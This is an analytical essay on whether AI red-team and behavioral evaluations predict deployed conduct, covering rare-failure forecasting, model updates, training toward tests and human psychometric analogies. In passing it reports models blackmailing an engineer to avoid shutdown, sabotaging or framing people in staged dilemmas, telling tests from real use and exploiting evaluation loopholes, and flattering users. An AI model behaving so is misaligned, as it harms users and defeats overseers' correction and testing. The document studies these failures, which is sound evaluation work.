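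*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies this 1983 rule to safety benchmarks. Ruling out a harm rate of 1% takes 299 clean prompts, so the 520 prompts of AdvBench, a public benchmark of harmful requests, are enough. Suppose a developer thinks a model's harm rate is equally likely to be 1% or 0.5%. By Kaur's formula, a clean result on all 520 prompts lowers the chance of the higher rate from 50% to about 7%. The same result is much weaker evidence about rarer harms. If the two candidate rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, it lowers the chance of the higher rate only to 44%.

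The trials also have to be independent. If the developer replays 1,000 negotiations 1,000 times each, the million trials sample the random variation in the model's answers, but they cover only 1,000 different situations. A kind of situation that always triggers the failure could still make up three in every 1,000 negotiations.

Trying harder to provoke misbehavior can provide more evidence than adding ordinary prompts. Kaur imagines a red team (people who try to provoke misbehavior) that succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. One failed attack would then provide as much evidence that a model is safe as about 4,400 benchmark prompts without misbehavior, if unsafe models misbehave on one in 1,000 of those prompts and safe models half as often. If the team also succeeds against 85% of safe models, a failed attack provides far less evidence. These success rates are invented,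 and a real team would have to measure its own on models already known to be safe or unsafe. The result would also only help show whether a model is safe or unsafe, so the developer would still need another way to estimate how often ordinary users will trigger the behavior.

### Extrapolating from the riskiest queries

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) gives a method for learning more from a test in which nothing goes wrong. A tally of failures counts both a refusal and a near miss as zero, though the model may have been a thousand times more likely to misbehave in the near miss. The method measures the probability of misbehavior on each query and uses the highest values to forecast how high the probabilities will go in a larger set of queries.

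1. For each test query, the researchers estimate its elicitation probability p, which is the probability that the model's answer shows the behavior. They can sample many answers, or choose one specific harmful answer and calculate its probability directly from the network.

2. They convert each probability to a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which spreads out very small values.

3. They take the ten highest scores and note what fraction S of the test queries lies above each one. When they plot log S against ψ, the points often lie close to a straight line, log S = aψ + b.

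4. They extend the line. In a deployment with n queries, the riskiest query should be about a one-in-n case, so they set S = 1/n, solve for ψ = −(log n + b)/a, and convert the result back to a probability.

A straight line on this scale means that each tenfold increase in the number of queries divides the exponent of the highest elicitation probability by a constant. Suppose the riskiest query in 100 has an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁸ and the riskiest in 1,000 has a probability of 10⁻⁴. The exponent has halved, so the forecast is 10⁻² for 10,000 queries and 10⁻¹ for 100,000. The test of 1,000 queries would almost certainly have shown no failures, yet the forecast is that a deployment 100 times as large will include a query that produces the behavior one time in ten.

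Jones and colleagues forecast three quantities this way. Worst-query risk is the highest elicitation probability among n queries. Behavior frequency is the share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds some threshold, such as one half. Aggregate risk is the chance of at least one failure when the model answers every query once:

aggregate risk = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)...(1 − pₙ)

Aggregate risk corresponds to the occurrence criterion. It can be high even if no single query is very dangerous, because many small probabilities add up.

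The main experiments used requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. The researchers had a model write 100,000 queries about each substance, made forecasts from 100 to 1,000 of them, and checked the forecasts against sets of 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast of worst-query risk was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when the researchers used 900 queries to forecast the risk across 90,000. The forecast was too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

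A factor of ten is a wide margin, and the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or about 50-fold, so some forecasts must have missed by far more. But the alternative is often a test result of zero, which gives no estimate. These figures are also mostly for the probability of one fixed harmful sentence. In a smaller experiment, the researchers sampled whole answers and counted those that contained a key piece of information. In 75% of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted whether the highest elicitation probability would exceed one half.

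Another experiment comes close to forecasting the worst deployer's rate. Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 system prompts for assistants in fields such as sales and medicine, with various personalities, and gave the model multiple-choice questions about seeking power or avoiding shutdown. They then forecast the highest probability of a bad choice under any prompt. Their forecasts were off by .05 on average, compared with .12 for the simpler method. When no prompt in the test set had raised the probability of a bad choice above one half, which is when a developer most needs a forecast, the errors were .14 and .18, a modest improvement. A model's multiple-choice answers also may not match what it does when it can act freely.

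All of these forecasts depend on test queries and deployment queries coming from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues ensured this by randomly splitting a single set of queries into the two groups. But real users change their requests as they learn what works, and attackers do so on purpose. The deployments in the experiments were also at most about 1,000 times the size of the test, because checking a forecast for billions of queries was impractical.

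### Later tests of the method

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, estimated the probability of any harmful answer instead of the fixed harmful sentence. Sampling until a rare answer turns up takes a lot of compute, so they altered the model's internal activity to make harmful answers more common and sampled from this unsafe version. They then weighted each answer by how likely the original model was to write it, relative to the unsafe version. This technique, called importance sampling, needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than sampling the original model repeatedly.

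The choice of criterion can change which model looks safer. In a test of five models on 313 harmful requests, Llama 3.1 8B answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully when it gave one answer to each. When it gave 10,000 answers to each, at least one was harmful for 74.0% of the requests. For Qwen2.5 7B, the share rose from 1.6% to 63.9%. Llama responded harmfully to fewer requests than Qwen when each gave only a few answers per request, but to more after about 1,000 answers. A buyer who wants the lower rate over a few answers and a regulator who asks whether harm ever occurs could therefore prefer different models.

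Small changes in wording also had large effects. Given a request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the model Phi-4 had about a one-in-a-million chance of giving a harmful answer. One of 25 rewordings raised that chance to 19%, although none of the 25 was designed as an attack.

Angell and colleagues then used 30% of 7,725 reworded requests to predict the highest risk in the other 70%, and the predictions were accurate. The test was easy because the second set was little more than twice the size of the first, and the random split put rewordings of nearly every request in both.

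*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) tested a harder case. It used real user prompts marked as toxic from WildChat, a public collection of conversations, to forecast the highest probability that a model's response would begin with an offensive word. The forecasts were too low for all eleven models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one example, chosen because its error was large, a forecast from 250 prompts to 2,050, only about eight times as many, was too low by a factor of about 60.

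Their analysis divides the forecast's error into parts. Chance in the ten highest scores tends to make the forecast slightly too high. If the true relation is curved rather than straight, the forecast can be too high or too low. If the test set happens to lack a rare and dangerous kind of query, the forecast will be too low, because the line describes only the common kinds.

This can happen even when both sets come from the same distribution. In one experiment by Jones and colleagues, a model had to keep a password secret, and 0.32% of the prompts were optimized attacks. A test set of 44 prompts has an 87% chance of containing none of these attacks, while a deployment of 891 prompts has a 94% chance of containing at least one. If the test set contains none, fitting the line to it more carefully won't reveal what the attacks do. Their queries for each substance all came from one model following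 similar instructions, so they probably included fewer such surprises than real traffic does.

The purchasing company has the same problem with its 4,000 past negotiations. Suppose the supplier goes bankrupt partway through one negotiation in 10,000. There is a 67% chance that the company's records include no such case, but its next 50,000 negotiations will include about five. If the records include none, and bankruptcies are what make the agent abandon its deals, then none of the ten riskiest records will involve a bankruptcy and the forecast will be too low.

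Forecasts are even less accurate when test prompts differ systematically from deployment prompts. When Schwarzer and Niekum drew the password tests only from the mildest family of prompts and the deployments from the others, the squared error of the forecast more than quadrupled. They also prove that two distributions of risk can be almost identical by the usual measures and still differ by any amount in their highest values, if the deployment is large enough. So a test set that resembles ordinary use on average may still be inadequate for rare failures. The developer has to look for the rare kinds of query directly, for example by asking which situations its deployers will face that the test set doesn't contain.

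## Models that are updated and trained on their own tests

A test result applies only to the agent as it was when tested, even if the test covers every kind of query. Employers can mostly ignore this limit when they test people, whose habits change slowly, but a developer can change an AI agent's habits overnight. The developer can also train the model on questions like those in the test, which raises the score whether or not the agent behaves better at work.

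### Four kinds of change

A deployed agent's configuration changes when it gets new weights, an edited system prompt, new tools or new memory, but some of the old evidence may still be usable. *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) quotes the professional standards for human testing, which tie validity to a proposed use of the scores. An update therefore matters to the purchasing company only if it changes what the company can infer from a score about how the agent negotiates with suppliers.

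| Change | What may still apply | How the company can check |
|---|---|---|
| New weights | The relation between score and conduct, but not the score | Run the old and new versions on the same games and records |
| Edited system prompt | Results from similar prompts on the same model | Repeat the game under the new prompt |
| New tool | Results from tasks that don't involve the tool | Test tasks where the tool offers a new way to misbehave |
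| New memory | Results from agents with similar notes | Test copies that hold notes from agents in use |

In Han and colleagues' games, a single instruction to be cooperative made Qwen3 235B far less cooperative, even though a prompt edit seems like the smallest of these changes.

Giving a model tools can matter as much as changing its weights. Nearly all the training meant to keep Anthropic's Claude 4 models harmless consisted of chats without tools. According to *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), this had been enough for models that people mostly chatted with. But the Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to prevent their own shutdown when researchers gave them tools and a fictional dilemma. Harmless behavior in chat would therefore have been poor evidence of how the same weights would behave with access to email.

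A company can also refuse updates. If it runs an open-weight model on its own servers, the weights can stay identical for ten years, whereas any employee would change in that time. The validity evidence then becomes outdated only because the model's surroundings change, as when suppliers learn how the agent bargains. In OpenAI's deployment study, rates of misbehavior often changed considerably within a single release, though edits to the system prompt may explain part of that. A company that refuses updates also misses the developer's fixes.

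### How long the evidence lasts

The study imagined at the start, which followed 300 human negotiators for a year, would be too slow for most commercial models. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) counts five major updates to GPT-4o in its first year in ChatGPT, each with new post-training. The four GPT-5 releases that Williams and colleagues studied came out between August 2025 and March 2026, about one every two months. A year-long study of any of them would have ended several versions too late. A model's name can stay in use after its weights have changed. RLHF Book's *An Introduction to Character Training* recounts that OpenAI moved to retire GPT-4o in February 2026, 21 months after its launch.

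The company can see whether agents keep their agreements by running 50,000 negotiations, which might take a week. Learning whether suppliers renew annual contracts takes a year, so the evidence on slow outcomes like that will always be about an earlier version of the model.

Suppose the company simply keeps using an old score. Let r be the test's validity for the version that took it, and let s be the correlation, across many models, between one version's conduct and its successor's. If the score is informative about later versions only through the conduct of the earlier ones, its validity after k updates is

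r × sᵏ

With r = .30 and s = .80, the validity is .24 after one update and .10 after five. Retesting each new version costs a few dollars and restores the validity to .30, but only if the coefficient still holds for that version, which requires four premises.

1. The company has tested the new version in the setup it will use.
2. The new version resembles the models behind the coefficient, both in how its developer trained it and in the range of its scores.
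3. A given score still reflects the same tendency as before.
4. The conduct that matters, and the circumstances in which it occurs, are still the ones for which researchers computed the coefficient.

The company can make sure of the first premise itself. The other three depend partly on facts that only the developer knows.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them toward impulsive actions. On Sunday, April 27, OpenAI edited the system prompt as a stopgap. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

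OpenAI had tested the update before release, so the first premise held. Results on the fixed tests, including most of those for behavior, looked good. In A/B tests, which give a small share of users the new version and compare their reactions with everyone else's, people seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI weighed their impressions against the other results and released the update.

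The second premise failed. OpenAI trains its models partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes answers, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The new version was therefore trained differently from its predecessors, so their good record was less relevant to it.

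The third premise is also open to doubt. OpenAI judges A/B tests partly by the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. A model that has learned to earn approval should do well on that measure even if its answers are bad for people, so the A/B result was weaker evidence for this version than it would have been for earlier ones.

As for the fourth, OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, so there was no established relation between a score and sycophantic behavior to carry over. Use of ChatGPT had also changed. OpenAI writes that far more people were asking it for deeply personal advice than a year before, which made the same degree of flattery more harmful.

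The developers had also tested many of the changes one at a time, and each had looked beneficial. A simple calculation shows how testing changes separately can mislead. Suppose an answer turns sycophantic when the model's tendency to please the user passes some threshold. This tendency varies between conversations along a bell curve, and the threshold lies three standard deviations above the average, so about 0.1% of answers are sycophantic. A change that raises the average by one standard deviation brings the rate to 2.3%, which a developer might accept in return for other gains. Three such changes together bring it to 50%, whereas adding up their separate effects would have predicted about 7%.

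The case shows that an update can change a model's conduct within a day while the usual tests still look fine. A buyer might not have known about the change, since OpenAI expected it to be subtle and didn't announce it proactively. The case can't show that an established validity coefficient broke down, because OpenAI published none. The explanation is also the company's own early assessment.

The developer also withdrew the update, and no employer can return a person to an earlier state. Once the old weights were restored, any evidence about them applied again.

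### Drift between other versions

GPT-4o was not the only model to get worse on one dimension after an update. Truong, Goodman and colleagues (2026), in *A Measurement Science Roadmap*, plot the safety of four versions of GPT-3.5 from 2023 on a common scale. Their estimate rose from −0.63 in January to 0.99 in June and fell to 0.02 in November. In the simplest version of the statistical model behind such scales, the chance of a safe answer is

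P = 1/(1 + e^−(safety − difficulty))

On a question of difficulty zero, the June version would answer safely 73% of the time and the November version 51%. Anyone who relied on the June score would have missed the decline. Truong and colleagues add that developers routinely release new versions without putting them on the same scale as their predecessors, even though methods for doing so exist.

The best recent evidence comes from OpenAI's deployment study. Between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, 11 of the 20 rates of misbehavior changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Williams and colleagues also tested directly whether the relation between test scores and behavior in use carries over to a new model. For each of nine kinds of disallowed content, they fitted a line relating earlier GPT-5 models' scores on OpenAI's difficult prompts to their actual rates in use. They then used that line to forecast GPT-5.4's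 rate from its score, as a company would use a validity coefficient from past versions.

The line did reasonably well where little had changed. It was more accurate than the simulated deployment for three of the five rates that moved by less than a factor of 1.5, but less accurate for all four that moved by more. This pattern is discouraging because a company most needs a forecast when something has changed, though it comes from only nine categories, and each line was based on at most three earlier models.

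Larger changes in what a model can do may lead to behavior that no earlier test covered. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model that could work on one task for a long time. Its persistence gave it more chances to take unwanted actions, and it failed in ways that existing tests had missed. OpenAI paused access to it. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) now lists monitoring and adversarial audits alongside fixed tests.

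Some traits may also carry over from one version of a model to the next. Developers often train a new model on answers written by another one, called the teacher. In *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, Engels and Nanda (2026) traced two odd traits of a Gemini model, confusion about the date and blackmail in a contrived scenario, largely to its teacher. For some small sets of prompts, switching to a different teacher removed the trait, while deleting the prompts did not. A developer who uses each version to teach the next may therefore pass on unintended traits that are hard to filter out.

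Evaluators therefore need to measure how much of a model's behavior persists from one version to the next. Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025) calls models' character traits "highly fluid and liable to change unexpectedly", and cites a brief period when the chatbot Grok sometimes identified as "MechaHitler". Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a way to quantify which pressures make a trait more common during reinforcement learning. If the method works at scale, developers might be able to predict changes in a model's traits from the training plan instead of discovering them afterward.

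### What training toward the test does to a coefficient

Training toward a test breaks the third premise, that a given score still reflects the same tendency. Let T be the part of a model's score that reflects its general tendency to cooperate, and let C be a gain that exists only on the test. If C is unrelated to both T and later conduct, it adds variance to the score but no covariance with the outcome. A coefficient of r therefore falls to

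r / √(1 + Var(C)/Var(T))

If C has the same variance across models as T, a coefficient of .50 falls to .50/√2, or .35. If C has three times the variance of T, it falls to .25.

If training on a test raised every model's score equally, the coefficient would not change, just as it would not if all job applicants exaggerated equally. But developers differ in how much they train on a given test, which a buyer usually can't see.

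The models with the lowest original scores may also gain the most. Suppose developers train each model until it has closed 80% of the gap between its original score and a perfect one. The differences between models shrink to a fifth of their original size, and the variance to a twenty-fifth. If the variance between models was 4 and the error variance stays at 1, reliability falls from .80 to .14. If the test's true correlation with conduct is .50, the observed correlation then falls from about .45 to about .19.

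A developer can inflate a score without training on the test, by testing many candidate versions and releasing the one that scores highest. Suppose 20 candidates are equally cooperative and the measurement error has a standard deviation of three percentage points. The highest score will overstate the winner's cooperation by an average of 1.87 standard deviations, or 5.6 points. A fresh test of the winner would remove this overstatement.

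### Coaching in human tests

People prepare for tests too. *Retesting in selection* (Hausknecht, Halpert and colleagues, 2007) pooled 107 samples of people who took tests of cognitive ability more than once. Scores rose by about .26 of a standard deviation, enough to move an average person from the 50th percentile to about the 60th. They rose more when people had coaching or saw the identical form again.

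This hardly affects a validity coefficient. If a random half of the applicants gain g standard deviations and the rest gain nothing, C has a variance of g²/4. With g = .26, a coefficient of .50 stays at .50 after rounding. A course that raised scores by a full standard deviation would lower it only to .45. It would fall to .35 only if half the applicants gained two standard deviations.

A gain of that size is easier to imagine in models than in people. A coach has a few weeks with a student, who remembers only part of the lessons, and test publishers keep the questions secret. A developer can generate tens of thousands of cases that resemble the test, train the model on all of them and check its score after every round.

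### An experiment on training toward the test

Kutasov and colleagues did this deliberately. They used staged dilemmas in which an agent could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime to reach its goal. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of them. They then trained it further on different sets of examples.

| Added training | Amount of text (tokens) | Misbehavior in the staged dilemmas |
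|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the assistant behaves well | 30 million | 15% |
| The same, with the assistant explaining its ethical reasons | 30 million | 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind | 85 million | 1% |
| Chats in which a user faces a dilemma and asks for advice | 3 million | 1% |

The last two rows have the same score but come from very different training. In the advice chats, the assistant has no tools and faces no temptation itself, so the examples hardly resemble the test. The advice-trained model also did best on a broader automated audit of misaligned behavior. Training on dilemmas like those in the test did not reduce misbehavior on the held-out audits. In the notation above, training on the dilemmas mostly raised C, whereas training on the advice chats also seems to have raised T.

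Training on advice chats did not work unless Claude rewrote each answer, as the final step of preparing the chats, to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave and why. Without that step, the misbehavior rate was 19%. Kutasov and colleagues conclude that models need to learn the reasons for good conduct as well as examples of it. A related experiment supports this conclusion. Training on documents about the constitution combined with stories about well-behaved AIs cut the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%, though neither the documents nor the stories resembled the test. The benefit of such documents lasted through later reinforcement learning.

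Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model, on staged dilemmas, and its blackmail rate was close to zero. Claude Opus 4.5 had no such training and scored 0%. But in audits that used situations far from those dilemmas, Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved far more often than Opus 4.5. A buyer could not have learned this from the blackmail test. The two models differ in other ways besides this training, so the comparison is less clean than the experiment. The audits are also tests, which Anthropic ran on its own models, and how their results relate to behavior in real use is still an open question.

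In *Training for Alignment*, Gao and Wolitzky (2026) model the same problem formally. A principal, such as a developer, can train an agent in only some situations. The agent follows its training in those situations, but elsewhere it acts on its own bias, which training has shifted only partway. In the basic model, the best policy is to over-correct. For example, a developer worried about flattery would train the agent to be harsher than anyone wants, so that it flatters less in untrained situations. A tester who looked only at the trained situations would then find the agent too harsh, even though it still flatters users elsewhere. If the agent's bias could vary across situations in any pattern, training in some situations would have no useful effect on the others, and the developer might as well train the most important situations directly.

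Lindsey (2026), describing Anthropic's recent experience in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts.

Some evidence suggests, however, that training to improve test scores can also improve behavior outside the tests. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents look for training methods that would improve scores on public safety benchmarks. The best methods for ten kinds of failure, including deception and sycophancy, also improved results on a held-out benchmark, in long audit conversations and in models up to 4.7 times as large. OpenAI also reports that after it built tests from the long-running model's real incidents, improving on those tests led to safer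 behavior in use.

These results may be consistent, because the AI agents had to improve several benchmarks at once, and a trick that works on one test is less likely to work on four. If each test has its own independent C, averaging m tests divides the variance of C by m. With four tests and a C that varies as much as T on each, a coefficient of .50 falls only to .45. OpenAI's tests also started from conduct that had occurred in use, which made them closer to the criterion.

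The purchasing company can't stop a developer from training on the prisoner's dilemma, which appears in many books. But it has records of 4,000 past negotiations that the developer has never seen. If its contract keeps these records out of the training data, the company can replay a sample of them on both the old and new versions after every update. With about 1,200 records for each version, it would have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the share of abandoned deals from 6% to 9%.

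## Whether the human figures are a ceiling, a floor or no guide

The purchasing company can replay its own records, but many buyers have only a vendor's test and no data on how well it predicts. They have to guess its validity, and the obvious starting point is the figures for humans, where good single predictors of job performance have validities of about .2 to .4. Some people would expect AI tests to predict less well than that, and others would expect them to predict better. The human figures may also be irrelevant.

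### The ceiling argument

1. Psychologists have worked on tests of people for about a century, and their good single tests reach .2 to .4.
2. Researchers understand AI models less well than people.
3. Tests of AI models are newer and less carefully checked.
4. A new test of an unfamiliar subject predicts conduct less well than an established test of a familiar one.

Therefore tests of AI models should have coefficients below .2 to .4.

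Good evidence supports the third premise. *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) corrects the first release of its own benchmark of strategic games. The software that read the models' answers had recorded default values as if the models had chosen them, and the benchmark had scored play against a wrong equilibrium. A finding about how framing changed the models' play came entirely from a zero that the analysis program had filled in.

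Tests of AI alignment also agree poorly with one another. *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (2026) reports that, across models, scores on different alignment tests correlate at only .107 on average. This is above chance, as shuffled scores gave averages between −.019 and .029. If a single underlying tendency affected all the tests equally, each test would correlate with it at √.107, or about .33.

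The fourth premise is the weak one. Human coefficients are low partly because performance over a year of work depends on things no test of an applicant could predict, such as a boss, a team, an illness or a divorce. A model with fixed weights is much less subject to such influences, so even a crude test might predict its behavior well. The simulation with public chats is already a counterexample. Its rankings of a few OpenAI models correlated at .57 on average with their rankings in real use, even though the method was new.

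The ceiling argument is more convincing for questionnaires that researchers took over from psychology without rebuilding them.

### The floor argument

1. Noise holds down the human coefficients, because most people take a test once and supervisors' ratings are unreliable.
2. Testers can remove this noise for models, which they can reset, copy and observe millions of times.
3. Nothing else about models lowers the correlation.

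Therefore tests of AI models should do at least as well as tests of people.

The first premise is true, but removing noise from the test would raise its validity only a little. The revised human figures already correct for unreliable ratings. If a cognitive ability test has a reliability of .80, making it perfectly reliable would raise its validity from .31 to .31/√.80, or .35. Most of what the test fails to predict is not due to noise in its scores. Models' scores can also have little noise and low validity. The self-descriptions that Contreras collected, for example, were very stable but barely matched human ratings.

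The third premise faces a more serious objection. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) says that testing before release has become harder because models more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations. Repeating a test removes neither problem. Most AI tests, unlike human ones, also have no validity coefficient that already reflects the effect of being tested.

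The advantages in the second premise help a company forecast a single agent's rate by running a copy of that agent on real work, but this doesn't raise the validity coefficient.

### The argument that the figures are no guide

1. A validity coefficient describes a test, a criterion and a set of units together.
2. The human coefficients come from people, while AI coefficients come from models, prompts or categories of behavior.
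3. These units differ in how much they vary and in how they are related, and the coefficient depends on both.

Therefore a coefficient from people implies nothing about the coefficient for models, in either direction.

The argument that human figures are no guide is the most logically sound of the three, but it may also rule out evidence that is useful for people. Every employer who adopts a test uses it on new applicants in a new job, and the validity of structured interviews varies by about .24 in either direction across settings. Employers still do better with the old figures than with none. If past results became worthless whenever there was a change in who or what was tested, nobody could learn anything about a new test until outcomes were known.

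The disagreement is really about how much weight the human figures deserve, and a small calculation shows how much depends on it. Suppose a company gives a conscientiousness questionnaire to 25 models and finds a correlation of zero with their later work, with a standard error of .20. In people, the average is .21 and the true values in different settings have a standard deviation of about .15. If the company treats its models as one more setting, it should weight each figure by one over its variance:

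weight of the human figure = (1/.15²) / (1/.15² + 1/.20²) = .64

The company's best estimate is then .64 × .21, or .13, with nearly two-thirds of the weight on studies of people. If the company thinks models could differ from people three times as much as human settings differ from one another, it should replace .15 with .45. The weight on those studies then falls to about a sixth, and the estimate falls to .03.

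The wider figure seems more reasonable for questionnaires, because the tendency to agree with every item affects people's scores only slightly but dominates the scores of many models. The human research may be more useful for its patterns than for its coefficients. For instance, tests close to the job predict better than tests of broad traits, probably because less can change between the test and the work, and that reason applies to models as well as people.

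### Three studies of questionnaires and behavior

Three further studies have compared models' answers to questionnaires with what the models do.

| | Models | Criterion | Unit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taubenfeld and colleagues | 25 | Advice in matched scenarios | A model, or a statement within one model | Inconsistent, sometimes negative |
| *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* | 16 | Reference letters, housing recommendations, moral advice | A model | Negative or weakly positive |
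| Song and colleagues | 8 | Probability of writing particular replies | A value or trait within one model | .28 to .31 for values, .11 to .26 for traits |

In *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) matched the questions to the behavior more closely than most studies do. They reworded 155 questionnaire statements as claims about the advice a model gives, and turned each into scenarios with two possible actions. In one, a user has five minutes to book a cheap trip to Iceland and hasn't checked their savings. The models answered each of 2,262 scenarios 20 times, and another model judged which action each answer recommended. To compare advice with self-reports, the researchers used only scenarios on which fewer than 70% of human raters agreed, so that models couldn't simply follow a clear social norm.

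All 25 models rated themselves in the lower half of the scale for impulsiveness, yet most recommended the impulsive action more than half the time. This mismatch matters less to a buyer than how the models rank, because how often a model picks the impulsive action depends on how tempting the researchers made it. But the self-ratings also often failed to predict which models would show more of a trait. Within single models, stronger agreement with a statement didn't reliably go with following it, and for several traits the relation was negative. Taubenfeld and colleagues present these results as scatter plots rather than coefficients, so they can't be compared with the human coefficient of .21.

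Part of the failure may come from restricted range. Even on dilemmas that split people evenly, an average of at least 83% of the answers from ten models from different series favored the same action. When models differ this little in their advice, ranking them would be hard even with a good questionnaire.

*Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025) used established questionnaires on sexism, racism and moral values. For sexism, the criterion was how much a model's reference letters for a woman called Kelly differed in wording from those for a man called Joseph. For racism, the model recommended neighborhoods in ten American cities, and the criterion was how much better the recommended neighborhoods were for white users than for Black users. For moral values, the criterion was the model's advice on everyday dilemmas.

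Random variation in the models' behavior can't explain the negative or only weakly positive correlations. The published averages and their spread over five runs imply a reliability of about .83 for the letters and .99 for the housing recommendations.

Other features of the criteria might explain part of it. The list of "communal" words counted in the letters includes "him" and "her". Since "her" is also the possessive form, a letter about a woman will look more communal for grammatical reasons. In the housing task, the racial gap was 0.01 for the smallest model, Gemma 3 1B, and grew from 0.86 to 3.21 between the smallest and largest versions of Qwen 2.5. A very small model may know too little about Chicago's neighborhoods to steer anyone toward or away from them. Larger models tended to show wider gaps and to score lower on the racism questionnaire, so knowledge could be producing both results.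 A buyer who trusted the questionnaire would still pick the wrong model.

The questionnaire scores correlated with one another as they do in people, even though they did not predict the models' behavior. For example, sexism and racism scores correlated at .47 across models.

In *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior*, Song, Choi and colleagues (2025) asked instead whether a model that rates, say, honesty-like values above power also favors replies that express them. They took 520 possible replies to 104 real requests for help or advice. Earlier, 681 people had rated how similar the replies were to their own thinking, and these ratings showed which values and traits each reply went with. The researchers then calculated how probable each reply was for each of eight open models and used those probabilities to rank the ten values and five traits.

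The rankings of values correlated at .31 and .28 with the rankings from two questionnaires, and the rankings of traits at .26 and .11. Two questionnaires on the same subject agreed much better with each other, at .74 for values and .77 for traits. Individual results ranged from −.80 to .90, which is less surprising given that a rank correlation over five traits has a standard error of about .50 when there is no real relation. Averaging eight independent models would reduce this to .18, so the results for traits can't be distinguished from zero. The results for values are more than two of their own standard errors above zero.

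These coefficients look much like human ones, but they measure whether two methods put one model's values in the same order, which is not what employers test for. They can't show which of two models is more honest. The method also assumes that a reply reveals the same value in a model as in the people who identified with it. Song and colleagues checked the materials on people, whose questionnaire answers predicted which replies they would identify with. This makes the replies a less likely cause of the poor results, although rating a reply is more like filling in a questionnaire than writing a reply is.

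Of the three arguments, the floor argument fits these results worst. Being able to reset the models and repeat the questions at will didn't produce a good predictor in any of the three studies. The results fit the ceiling argument, but only for questionnaires derived from human ones. They can't establish a typical coefficient for AI tests, because the average of a correlation over models and a correlation over values would describe neither.

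### Games and later conduct

The purchasing company relies on a game instead of a questionnaire. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) proposes a set of 38 games for this purpose, arguing that certifying agents by their abilities misses whether they cooperate and build trust. That is a good reason to want such a test, but it doesn't show that the games predict how agents treat real partners.

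No published study appears to have correlated cooperation in games with cooperative conduct, such as keeping agreements, in realistic work. The closest is Kumar and colleagues' study of 41 open models, which used the quality of the work as its criterion. After the models played six games, teams of agents analyzed artificial datasets on subjects such as ecology and medicine and wrote a scientific report. Four teams worked in sequence and shared one budget, so a wasteful team could leave the others unable to finish. An AI judge scored the reports for accuracy, quality and completeness on scales from 0 to 1. The study included 17,388 runs.

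The most consistent predictor of the models' report scores was their play in a team production game. Ten players in two teams each draw between 0 and 10 units from a common pool and pay for what they draw. A team's output depends on its members' draws multiplied together, so one player who draws nothing ruins it. Models that drew more wrote worse reports on all three measures. After controlling for model size and ability, drawing one standard deviation more was associated with scores .02 lower for accuracy, .16 lower for quality and .23 lower for completeness.

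Kumar and colleagues read this as a sign that cooperative models do better work, but the game is ambiguous. If everyone draws 5 units, the team's output is 23, below the 50 needed for the reward. If everyone draws 6, it is 54, and drawing more is wasteful. Drawing more is therefore cooperative up to 6 units and greedy beyond that, and the average draw doesn't show which of the two is happening.

The other games gave mixed results. Models that made more effort in a coordination game wrote more accurate but less complete reports. Taking more from a shared resource was associated with much higher quality (coefficient .65), but taking more in a version of that game with punishments was associated with much lower quality (−.52). Large, opposite coefficients like these often appear when a regression includes two nearly identical predictors.

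Of the 18 coefficients linking games to outcomes, 17 had intervals that excluded zero, but those intervals are probably far too narrow. The regression treats 3,473 combinations of model and working conditions as its units, although a model's game scores are the same in all of its combinations. The real number of units is at most 41, from 12 families, and the regression estimates the effects of 11 model characteristics from them.

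One comparison changed the prompt instead of the model. Telling agents to reason about what the other players were thinking made them more cooperative in the games. In the science projects, the same instruction improved completeness by .02 and had no clear effect on accuracy or quality, so a company that used the games to choose a prompt for such projects would have gained little.

### What carries over as a method

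Although a buyer can't apply a validity coefficient from human studies to an AI model, researchers can use the same precautions that make such a coefficient believable. The first is to record the forecast before seeing the outcome. A researcher who compares six games with three outcomes has 18 correlations to test. If no game predicted any outcome and the tests were independent, the probability that at least one would pass the usual 5% threshold is 1 − .95¹⁸, or about 60%. OpenAI's team avoided this problem in its deployment simulation by registering its forecasts in advance.

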